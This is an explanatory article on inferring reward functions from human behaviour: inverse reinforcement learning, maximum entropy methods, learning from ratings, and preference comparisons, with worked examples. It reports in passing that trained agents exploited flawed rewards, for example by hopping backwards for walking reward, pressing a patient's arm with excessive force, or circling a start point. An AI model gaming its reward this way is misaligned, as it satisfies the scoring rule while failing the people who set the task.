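# Inferring Reward Functions from Human Behaviour: Demonstrations, Comparisons and Other Evidence

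## What it means to infer a reward function from behaviour

Reward inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from what they do. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives each step or outcome a number for how good it is for the person. The idea comes mainly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In ordinary reinforcement learning, somebody writes the reward function and the program searches for behaviour that scores well. Reward inference starts with the behaviour and works back to the reward function. The computer scientist Stuart Russell defined the task in 1998 under the name inverse reinforcement learning, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) repeats his definition: given measurements of an agent's behaviour and sensory inputs,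 and a model of its environment, determine the reward function that the agent is optimising.

Economists have worked on nearly the same problem for decades. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives examples: a labour economist watches workers choose between job offers, a health economist studies how physicians trade risk against benefit, and an engineer records expert drivers in traffic. Each has a log of decisions but does not observe the reward. Machine learning researchers began with expert demonstrations of this kind, and now also use comparisons, corrections, shutdowns and chat logs as evidence.

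### A walk across a room

A small example, adapted from an illustrative grid world in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), introduces the vocabulary. A person wants to reach the far side of a room. Reaching it adds 10 to the total reward, and each step subtracts 1. The short route takes 4 steps, 2 of them on a rug. The long route takes 6 steps and goes around the rug. An observer, such as a household robot that will later cross the same room, is trying to infer whether the person minds walking on the rug. Let w be the penalty for each rug step.

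A *state* is the situation at one moment, here the square the person is standing on. An *action* is what the person does there, such as stepping left. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, so each of the two routes is a trajectory. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. The return is 10 − 4 − 2w, or 6 − 2w, for the short route and 10 − 6, or 4, for the long route.

Many problems also call for *discounting*, which makes later rewards count for less. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, the return becomes

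G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the second, and so on. At γ = 0.9, a prize of 10 that arrives on the fourth step contributes 7.29, and the same prize on the sixth step contributes 5.90. A walk across a room has a natural end, and for tasks of that sort the usual choice is to add up the rewards without a discount. The rug example does so.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, including the squares of the room that the person never visits. In the room, a step to the left always lands one square to the left, but in general an action's outcome can depend on chance (a wheel slips, another driver brakes), so the same policy can produce different trajectories. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The states, actions, outcome probabilities, rewards and discount rate together form a *Markov decision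 process*.

### Why designers infer rewards

A reward function can look easy to write in a simple setting, but it is hard to write in almost any other. Driving is the best-documented case. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that trained simulated or real vehicles by reinforcement learning, and studied ten of the reward functions closely. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the returns of two imaginary trajectories: one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return. This mistake is easy to make, because if staying parked scores zero, crashing scores higher whenever the points for half a journey outweigh the penalty for the collision.

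Knox and colleagues then asked how rarely a car would have to crash for each of nine reward functions to favour driving over staying parked. Even the strictest favoured driving when the car crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American of 16 or 17, based on a rough estimate of how often such teenagers crash. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where road safety doesn't matter. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen the numbers in their reward functions, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably.

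Large language models now do much of this adjusting. They write the reward as program code, a training run produces a policy, and the model revises the code based on the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of such methods, found that high scores still did not guarantee the intended behaviour, partly because the scoring rules were flawed. In HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, simple scripted policies could earn the built-in rewards for walking and crawling by hopping while facing backwards or by rocking in place. In another simulation, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people, both of them authors, rated the naturalness of the behaviour, so the ratings carry limited weight, but the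 findings about hopping and contact force do not depend on them.

Writing a reward function is difficult partly because the designer has particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that a reward that leads to good behaviour in those situations may lead to bad behaviour on a new kind of terrain. People also often cannot state their own trade-offs. A competent driver balances speed, comfort, the law and the distance to the next car without being able to say how many seconds of delay are worth one metre of distance. Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave this as a reason to learn from the driving itself in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

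Copying the driver is enough for some purposes, but a copied policy does not include the purpose of the behaviour. Suppose a robot copies a person who walks around the rug, and the rug is then removed. The robot will still take the six-step route, whereas one that had learned the penalty for stepping on the rug could work out that the four-step route is now better. Ramachandran and Amir argue that a reward function is usually the shortest and most transferable description of a task, because anyone who has it can compute a new policy when the environment changes. They add that the reward is sometimes interesting for its own sake, for instance to someone modelling animal learning or an opponent at poker.

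### Candidates, a human model and Bayes' rule

The inverse problem has three parts. The first is a set of candidate reward functions, each with a prior probability for how plausible it seemed before anyone watched the person. In the room example, the candidates might be w = 0 (the person does not mind the rug) and w = 2 (the person minds it quite a lot).

The second part is a *human model*, which gives the probability of the observed behaviour under each candidate. Something of this kind is unavoidable, since behaviour is evidence about wants only given some view of how wants produce behaviour. The simplest model would have the person always choose the option with the highest return. That is too brittle. A single absent-minded step would rule out the true reward function for good. Most of the field therefore uses a softer rule, in which better options are more likely and worse ones remain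 possible. A person who follows it is *Boltzmann-rational*:

P(c | R) = exp(β · G(c)) / Σ exp(β · G(c′))

Here c is the option that the person chose, R is the candidate reward function, and G(c) is the return of c under R. The sum runs over every option c′ in the *choice set*, the options that the person is assumed to have chosen from. The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. The probabilities depend on the returns only through their differences. If one of two options has a return 2 higher than the other, the person picks it with probability 0.88 at β = 1 and with probability above 0.999 at β = 5.

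There is more than one way to derive the exponential. Economists suppose that a person adds a random disturbance to the value of each option and then picks the option with the highest total. If the disturbances follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the same formula, as Kang shows. Jeon and colleagues instead suppose that a person settles for an option that is, on average, within some margin of the best, and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β. These derivations show what one has to believe about a person to use the formula, but they don't establish that people really choose this way.

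Ramachandran and Amir apply the same rule to each action separately. Instead of the return of a whole route, they use the expected return of taking an action and acting optimally afterwards. They also assume that the person's policy does not change over time, so they can multiply the probabilities of separate actions.

Bayes' rule is the third part, and it turns the probability of the behaviour given the reward into the probability of the reward given the behaviour:

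P(R | c) = P(c | R) · P(R) / Σ P(c | R′) · P(R′)

P(R) is the prior probability of a candidate R, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the candidates R′. A candidate becomes more probable to the extent that the observed behaviour is more probable under it than under its rivals. The sum is easy to calculate with two candidates, but no computer can carry it out exactly for a reward function with thousands of adjustable numbers, so practical methods either approximate it or find only the single reward function that makes the data most probable.

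### The first calculation

Suppose the observer considers w = 0 and w = 2 equally likely, assumes β = 1, and sees the person take the long route. If w = 0, the long route returns 4 and the short one 6, so the person takes the long route with probability e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁶), which is 0.12. If w = 2, the short route returns 2, and the probability of taking the long route rises to e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²), or 0.88.

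| Candidate | Return, short route | Return, long route | Probability of the long route | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| w = 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Belief in w = 2 thus rises from 0.50 to 0.88. If the person takes the long route again the next day, and the two choices are independent, it reaches 0.98. The last column matches the probabilities of the long route only because the starting odds are even and the numbers are symmetrical. An observer who began with 0.10 on w = 2 would be at 0.45 after one long-route choice.

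This is a lot to conclude from two walks across a room, and the observer's confidence depends on three assumptions that the walks did not test. One is the value of β. If the person is much more haphazard, with a β of 0.1, the first walk should have raised the observer's probability only from 0.50 to 0.55.

The result also depends on which candidates the observer considers, here w = 0 and w = 2. If the true cost is w = 1, both routes return 4 and the person will take each about half the time. The observer's belief will then drift between 0 and 2, and it can never settle on 1 because 1 is not a candidate. The candidates also leave out other motives, such as going the long way round to look out of the window.

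The calculation also assumes that the person chose between exactly these two routes. If a box had been blocking the short one, the long route would have had probability 1 whatever the person thought of the rug, so belief should have stayed at 0.50. Mistakes of all three kinds are common enough that researchers study their consequences as a separate subject.

### Too little data, and data of the wrong kind

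Suppose now that all the assumptions hold, that w could be any number, and that the person takes the long route on about 88 per cent of trips. After ten trips, w could plausibly lie anywhere between about 1 and 3. This uncertainty comes from having too little data, so after 10,000 trips the observer can estimate w to within a few hundredths.

The observer was told that the goal was worth 10, but could not have inferred this from the person's choices between the two routes. If the goal were worth 20, both routes would return 10 more, so the difference between them and the probability of choosing either one would stay the same. The same is true for any other value, including zero, however many trips the observer sees. Jeon and colleagues likewise note that, in their own grid, comparing two routes that both end at the goal provides no information about the goal. A demonstration can provide some,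 because the person could have gone somewhere else and did not.

Researchers call this situation *partial identifiability*, meaning that several reward functions fit the data equally well and more of the same data would not separate them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) model a data source as a function from the true reward function to what an observer would see with unlimited observations. An observer who has only that source cannot distinguish two reward functions with the same output. The algorithm in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) separates this uncertainty from the uncertainty caused by limited data. Unlimited data would give the exact limits of the set of possible reward functions, but with a finite sample the algorithm has to estimate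 them.

The problem also arises outside artificial choices between two routes. Ramachandran and Amir describe an expert who keeps steering back to one state, from which the expert randomly either stays put or moves to one of two others. A high reward in any of the three states would explain the behaviour. Kang shows that infinitely many reward functions fit an expert's policy even when the observer knows that policy completely, and that this holds "regardless of how rich the data is" unless the observer adds some assumption about the reward itself.

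Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward function will be used. Skalse and colleagues count it as harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. For a robot that will only ever choose between the short route and the long one, the exact value of the goal makes no difference. But it does matter in a bigger room where the only way across takes 12 steps and the robot can stay where it is for a return of 0. Crossing returns −2 if the goal is worth 10, so the robot should stay, but 8 if the goal is worth 20, so it should cross. The 10,000 trips in the smaller room fit both values, so they can't settle which choice is right.

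## Demonstrations, 2000 to 2010

The earliest algorithms for reward inference started with the ideal case, in which the expert acts perfectly and the observer already knows the expert's action in every state. Even then, a great many reward functions are consistent with the expert's behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the complete set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. They treated the size of that set, which they called degeneracy, as a key difficulty in every version of the problem.

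### What a perfect expert reveals

Suppose a person can be in only two places, a desk and a window, and at each step can stay or switch. The person always goes to the window and stays there. Let r_D and r_W be the rewards for a step spent at the desk and at the window, and let the discount factor γ be 0.9. Staying at the window forever is worth r_W + 0.9r_W + 0.81r_W + …, or 10r_W. Starting from the desk is worth r_D + 9r_W. The policy is optimal if 10r_W ≥ r_D + 9r_W, which simplifies to r_W ≥ r_D. We can infer only this inequality from the behaviour.

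The same reasoning works for any finite number of states. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write the rewards as a list r with one number per state. The values of following the expert are then v = r + γP\*v, where the table P\* holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's actions. Solving for v gives (I − γP\*)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. If P_a is the corresponding table for another action a, the expert's policy is optimal exactly when

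(P\* − P_a)(I − γP\*)⁻¹r ≥ 0 for every alternative a

In words, the next state must be at least as valuable, on average, after the expert's action as after any other action. A list of zeros, or any other constant list, satisfies all these inequalities whatever the expert does, because it makes every behaviour equally good.

Ng and Russell used two preferences to choose among the rewards that fit. They favoured rewards under which the expert's action beats the next-best action by the widest margin, summed over all states. They also favoured simple rewards, with zeros in most states, so they subtracted from the summed margin a number λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values. With an upper limit on the size of each reward, the result is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

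In the desk example, the summed margin is 2(r_W − r_D) and the penalty is λ(|r_W| + |r_D|). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the best choice for any λ below 2 is 1 for the window and −1 for the desk. The −1 comes from the margin rule. The person has given no sign of disliking the desk, and a reward of 0 there would explain the behaviour equally well. For any λ above 2, the best choice is again the trivial answer, zero for both places. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists and suggest setting λ just below it.

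### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, found an exact form for part of the ambiguity while working on a different problem. A program that learns by trial and error learns slowly when the only reward comes at the end of a long task, so designers add small rewards for progress, but these can encourage the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides with the same title, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, one move forward and one move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Something similar happened in a 1998 bicycle simulation, where the program rode in circles around its starting point.

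The remedy is to take the bonus back when the bicycle retreats. More generally, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each move from s to s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the additions sum to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

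Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. (If the task ends, the potential of the final state must be zero.) All trajectories from the same starting state therefore lose the same amount, and their ranking does not change.

A three-state example shows how different two such reward functions can look. A person at A can go to the goal directly or through B. Let γ be 0.9 and the potentials be 4 at A, 10 at B and 0 at the goal.

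| Move | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 4 |
| B to goal | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| A to goal | 6 | 6 + 0 − 4 = 2 |

Under the original reward, the route through B returns −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and the direct route returns 6. After shaping, the returns are 4 and 2. Under the original reward, the person dislikes the trip to B but makes it for a large prize at the end, whereas under the shaped reward the person enjoys going to B and gets nothing from the last step. No demonstration starting at A can distinguish the two rewards. This is true even if the person is imperfect, because the returns differ by 2 in both cases, so with β = 1 the probability of taking the route through B is 0.88 under either reward.

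Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number may alter the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment. Designers could use the theorem to identify which hints are safe to add. But it also means that infinitely many rewards have the same optimal policy, so an observer trying to recover a person's reward faces this ambiguity even before seeing any behaviour.

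### Matching the expert without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng found a way to match an expert's performance without identifying the expert's reward function. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s, such as which lane a car is in or whether it has just hit another car, and w lists the unknown weights. Let μ(π) be the expected discounted total of each feature under policy π. The policy's expected return is then w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature totals have the same expected return whatever the weights are, so a program that matches the expert's totals performs as well as the expert.

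For example, in the room with the rug from the previous section, a person who takes the long route on 88 per cent of trips averages 0.24 rug steps and 5.76 steps in all. A robot that mixes the two routes in the same proportions has the same averages, so it does exactly as well as the person whether the rug penalty is 0, 2 or 50. It also repeats the person's mistakes. If the true penalty is 2, always taking the long route would return 4, while the person and the robot both average 3.76.

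Exact matching isn't necessary. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1 and the robot's feature totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, then

|w · μ(robot) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ε

To get that close, the program starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for weights under which the expert outperforms it by as much as possible. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to its collection, and then looks for new weights under which the expert outperforms everything in the collection. It stops when no weights make the expert better than every policy in the collection by more than ε. The designer can then pick one of the policies by hand, or the program can mix them, choosing one at random before each run.

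Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds and calculate how many demonstrations are enough. For k features, a discount factor γ, an allowed error ε and a failure probability δ, m demonstrations suffice if m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ). With 64 features, an error of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95 per cent confidence, this is about 100,000 demonstrations. The bound covers the worst case. In tests on a 128-by-128 grid with rewards in a few regions, the program approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than were needed by methods that copied the expert's actions.

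In the driving test, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style of hitting as many cars as possible, and the program imitated all five. In the nasty style, the human driver was in collision about 12 per cent of the time and the learned policy 13 per cent. The researchers had no true reward to score against and chose each final policy by inspection, so the results are evidence that the program could imitate the driver, but not that it inferred the correct rewards. The learned reward weights were mostly sensible. However, in one style the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, yet the weight on collisions was slightly positive, meaning that the inferred reward favoured hitting cars.

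Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* interprets these weights as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the program's attempts so far. Weights can do this well without describing anything the expert wants. The guarantee also holds only where the expert gave the demonstrations. The reason to infer a reward was that a robot could then work out a new route once the rug was gone, and matching feature totals doesn't help with that.

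### Experts who make mistakes

If the person at the window absent-mindedly walks back to the desk once, and an observer treats that step as optimal too, then r_D must be at least r_W. Combined with the earlier inequality, this gives r_D = r_W, which rules out every informative reward function.

Ramachandran and Amir replaced the inequalities with the Boltzmann rule, applied to each action separately:

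P(a | s, R) = exp(β · Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q\*(s, a′))

Here Q\*(s, a) is the expected return, under R, of taking a and then acting optimally. If the window's reward is 1 higher than the desk's and β is 1, the person chooses the window with probability 0.71. From a perfect expert's choice, an observer could infer only that r_W was at least r_D. From a noisy expert's error rate, an observer who knows β can also infer how large the difference is. If β is unknown, the error rate doesn't determine the difference, because halving the difference and doubling β gives the same rate.

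The sum in the denominator has only one term for each action available in the state, perhaps five or ten in all. These terms are hard to compute because each Q\* depends on everything that might happen afterwards, so the observer has to solve the whole planning problem again for every candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir avoid the sum over all candidates in Bayes' rule by taking a random walk through the space of reward functions and comparing only neighbouring candidates. They reduce the computation needed for planning by adjusting the previous optimal policy at each step, since a small change in reward usually changes the policy only slightly.

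As a shortcut in their derivation, they treat the denominators in the action probabilities as constants, although these change with R. Without the denominators, adding 1 to the reward of every state would make a reward function score higher, even though it would still predict exactly the same actions. An implementation should keep the denominators when comparing reward functions.

Ramachandran and Amir also give a Bayesian interpretation of Ng and Russell's preference for simple rewards. They show that the older algorithm finds the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which assumes that most rewards are close to zero. This preference is thus a belief about the person, held before seeing any behaviour. They also prove that an observer who has to act on an uncertain reward should average the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, and follow the optimal policy for that average.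 In tests on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method came closer than Ng and Russell's to both the true reward and the best policy. The tests used two simulated experts, one that had nearly finished learning the task and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead.

### Probabilities for whole routes

Many different patterns of behaviour have the same feature totals, so feature matching alone does not determine which pattern to choose. Suppose the room has a middle route of five steps, one of them on the rug. A person who takes the long route on 88 per cent of trips and the short one on the rest has the same average feature totals as a person who takes the long route on 76 per cent and the middle one on 24 per cent. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the distribution with the greatest *entropy*, a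 measure of how spread out probabilities are, among all those that match the totals. Under that distribution, the person takes the long route on about 80 per cent of trips, the middle one on 17 per cent and the short one on the rest.

This principle leads to the exponential formula again. A path ζ with feature counts f(ζ) has probability

P(ζ | w) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Σ exp(w · f(ζ′))

The weights absorb β, and the sum now runs over every path the person could have taken. With three choices at each junction, there are 59,049 paths of ten decisions and about 200 trillion of thirty, so listing them all is impractical. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the destination. For each state, they add up the exponentiated rewards of all ways of finishing the trip, reusing the totals already computed for later states. Ratios of these totals give the probability of each action, and a second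 pass, forwards from the start, gives the expected number of visits to each state. The program then adjusts the weights in proportion to the gap between the person's feature counts and the model's. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies once the two sets of counts match.

The two exponential models can assign different probabilities to equally good paths. For example, three such paths might lead from A to B, with one leaving on its own at the first junction and the other two sharing a first stretch before they separate. Under Ramachandran and Amir's formula, the lone path has probability 50 per cent and the others 25 per cent each, because the person chooses between two actions at the first junction. The percentages can differ on the way back. Under the maximum entropy model, each path has probability one third in both directions. Ziebart and colleagues count this as an advantage, since better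 paths are then always more probable. This advantage concerns consistency, and whether people choose junction by junction or route by route is a separate, empirical question.

Their model also has a weakness when outcomes depend on chance, because it then uses an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. Suppose a person can choose between a gamble with equal chances of +2 and −2 and a certain 0. The gamble has a weight of (e² + e⁻²)/2, or 3.76, and the certain outcome has a weight of 1, so the model predicts that the person will choose the gamble 79 per cent of the time, although the expected rewards are equal. An observer using the model would therefore wrongly infer that an indifferent person prefers certainty.

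Road networks have little of this randomness, and Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on one. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. The map had over 300,000 road segments. They described each path by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and used one set of weights for all the drivers. They fitted the models to a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403, giving them the start and destination of each trip.

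| Model | Average share of route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Action by action, most probable path | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Action by action, lowest-cost path | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on every measure, by statistically significant margins. Most of the improvement over the fastest route, however, comes from learning drivers' preferences at all, since the action-by-action model already accounts for over five of the 6.4 percentage points in the first column. Maximum entropy's advantage over that model is larger in the last column, where it gives a typical trip nearly three times the probability. Good probabilities matter for uses such as guessing a driver's destination from the first part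 of a trip. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used similar data for this and two other prediction tasks.

Economists had earlier built similar models in *dynamic discrete choice*, a field that John Rust surveyed in 1994. In these models, a worker or a firm plans ahead in a Markov decision process, and at every step a random disturbance that the economist cannot see changes the value of each option. Gumbel disturbances again produce exponential probabilities. A person in the economists' model knows that more disturbances will come and so values having several options open, whereas the person in Ramachandran and Amir's model plans as if every later step will be optimal. If outcomes are certain, future rewards are not discounted and the disturbances average zero, the economists' model gives the same path probabilities as maximum entropy.

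### What a demonstration assumes

All of these methods assume that the person knows the task and how the world responds to actions. A driver who has never heard of a shortcut will appear to dislike it, because the observer computes the value of each action from the true map. The observer must also know how the world responds. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), Abbeel and Ng's method assumes that the observer knows the dynamics well enough to solve the task once it has a reward.

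Using these denominators means assuming that the person could have chosen any of the options in the sum. Ziebart and colleagues trained their model on a smaller set of reasonably good paths, mainly for speed, and so assumed that drivers had chosen from that set. A taxi driver might also be following a passenger's directions, in which case the weights describe the passenger's preferences or a mix of the passenger's and the driver's.

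The methods also rely on the person acting to achieve an outcome, not to teach. Someone showing a robot how to avoid a rug may go much further around it than necessary to make the point, and an observer who doesn't allow for this will overestimate the penalty for crossing the rug. In Abbeel and Ng's test, the researcher was likewise driving to show the program different styles. That does little harm if the aim is to copy the style, but it would matter to anyone trying to infer what the driver wanted.

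The final assumption is that the person has finished learning. Ramachandran and Amir assume that their expert follows a fixed policy and does not try actions merely to explore. Someone in a new city who takes a street to find out where it goes violates both conditions. Inferring rewards from people who are still learning requires a different model of human behaviour.

The linear programme from 2000 remains in use despite these restrictions. Zhu and colleagues recommend it for psychology and neuroscience, where researchers infer rewards from the behaviour of people and animals and need a method that gives the same answer each time. Given the expert's full policy on a simulated 16-by-16 grid, the programme recovered a reward in 1.65 seconds. This reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one, where 1 means identical proportions and a random reward would score about 0. Its optimal policy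 agreed with the expert's in 94 per cent of states. The disagreement in the remaining states may arise because the inequalities allow ties.

In a second simulation, an expert chased a target around a larger grid, and the target jumped to a random square after each capture. Under a single fixed reward, the expert's moves contradict one another, so the programme is likely to return zeros. Zhu and colleagues solved this by cutting the recording at each jump and inferring a separate reward for each piece. They supplied the jump times themselves, but a researcher studying a real animal would have to estimate when its goal had changed.

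## Comparisons and ratings, from 2008 to language models

A demonstration requires someone who can do the task. Few people can fly a simulated helicopter or steer a robot with a dozen joints, but many can watch an attempt and tell whether it went well. Ratings and comparisons require only that judgement. For a rating, a person watches the program act and presses a key for good or bad. For a comparison, the person watches two attempts and says which is better. Comparisons later became the usual evidence for training language models, partly because ratings proved hard to interpret.

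### Ratings as labels

Some earlier researchers added a person's ratings to the environment's reward and trained a program to maximise the discounted total. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, dropped the environment's reward and treated each rating as a label on a recent action. Their program learns to predict the rating and takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future ratings, because Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term consequences before rating it.

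In their tests, the prediction was a weighted sum of features. After a rating h for an action with features f, the program adjusts its weights w:

w ← w + α(h − w · f)f

Here α is a small step size. If the program predicted 0.2 and the trainer gives 1, the error is 0.8, and the update raises the prediction for similar actions. The weights stay the same if the trainer presses nothing, since the trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped watching.

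People also take time to react, and in a fast task the program has already taken other actions by the time the rating arrives. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, divided the credit among recent actions according to how likely each was to be the one the trainer meant. In one of their tasks, Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb a hill. The program acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed the trainer's delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If a rating arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

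Nine people, four of them without a computer science background, trained programs to play Tetris. By the third game, the programs cleared an average of 66 lines per game, while the fastest-learning earlier method that Knox and Stone list cleared about 5. But the human-trained programs stopped improving early, and other programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game after thousands of games of practice. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people used a version of the method with a neural network to train programs to play the video game Bowling. After 15 minutes, every program matched or beat the trainers' own average score.

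### Why a +1 is not a reward of 1

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the program improves, and called the human reward function a moving target. If they are right, a +1 given early in training does not mean the same thing as a +1 given later. They chose a learning rule that could follow such changes, but did not test whether trainers' standards actually rise.

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) compared two accounts of what a teacher expects from a learner. In the first, the learner tries to maximise its total reward. In the second, it treats each rating as a comment on the action. People's ratings in a virtual animal-training task fitted the second account better, both when they judged isolated actions and when they taught a learner over time. A later journal article by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, *People teach with rewards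 and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, contrasted the same two accounts.

A trainer who gives a dog +1 for each step towards a door and 0 for each step away is making sensible comments on its behaviour. But a dog that maximised its total would walk back and forth forever, like the bicycle in the previous section.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether ratings depend on what the learner has been doing. The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a needlessly long detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog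 took the long detour. The table shows how people rated the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People thus tended to reward a step from a dog that had been bad and punish the same step from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that a rating measures the *advantage* of an action, meaning how much better it is than the learner's current behaviour:

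A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the expected return of following the current policy from state s. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the learner nearly always takes the worst action, the middle action has an advantage of about 2 − 1 = 1. If the learner later comes to take the best action nearly always, the middle action has an advantage of about 2 − 3 = −1. The trainer's rating of the middle action therefore changes from positive to negative even though the trainer's reward function stays the same.

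The dog study is good evidence that ratings depend on the learner's behaviour, but the advantage formula only partly fits its results. A dog that kept taking the detour did no better or worse than before, so its step had an advantage of zero. Yet people gave it the lowest average rating of the three. They may have been punishing it for repeating a mistake.

Their algorithm, COACH, uses ratings to change the policy directly, without predicting ratings. A positive rating makes the action more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. If ratings equal advantages, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve. In a demonstration, one of the researchers trained a wheeled robot to perform five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned three of the five, and it also unlearned behaviour that had been rewarded. After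 many rapid rewards for staying still, its predicted rating for that action was so high that a single later reward lowered the estimate, and the robot moved off.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can still behave sub-optimally when people base their feedback on reward, on the desired policy or on advantage, and proved that a modified version converges for all three. These guarantees concern the program's final behaviour. To recover a reward function from ratings, an observer would also need to know what the trainer expected when giving each one. The same is true of thumbs-up buttons in chat products.

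### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Comparing two options removes the baseline if both start from the same situation. In the example above, the best action beats the middle one by 3 − 2 = 1 whatever the learner has been doing, because V(s) is the same for both and cancels.

In the best-known method, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They used the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps of clip A, then

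P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and a β of 1. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other.

A neural network supplies the predicted rewards. To train it, the program minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, a measure of how badly its predictions fit the answers:

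loss = −Σ [μ log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − μ) log P(B preferred to A)]

The sum runs over all the comparisons, and μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B, and ½ for a tie. If the person cannot compare the clips, the program discards the pair. If the predicted totals are 3 for A and 1 for B, the probability of A is 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if the person chooses A and 2.13 if they choose B, so a surprising answer changes the network much more than an expected one.

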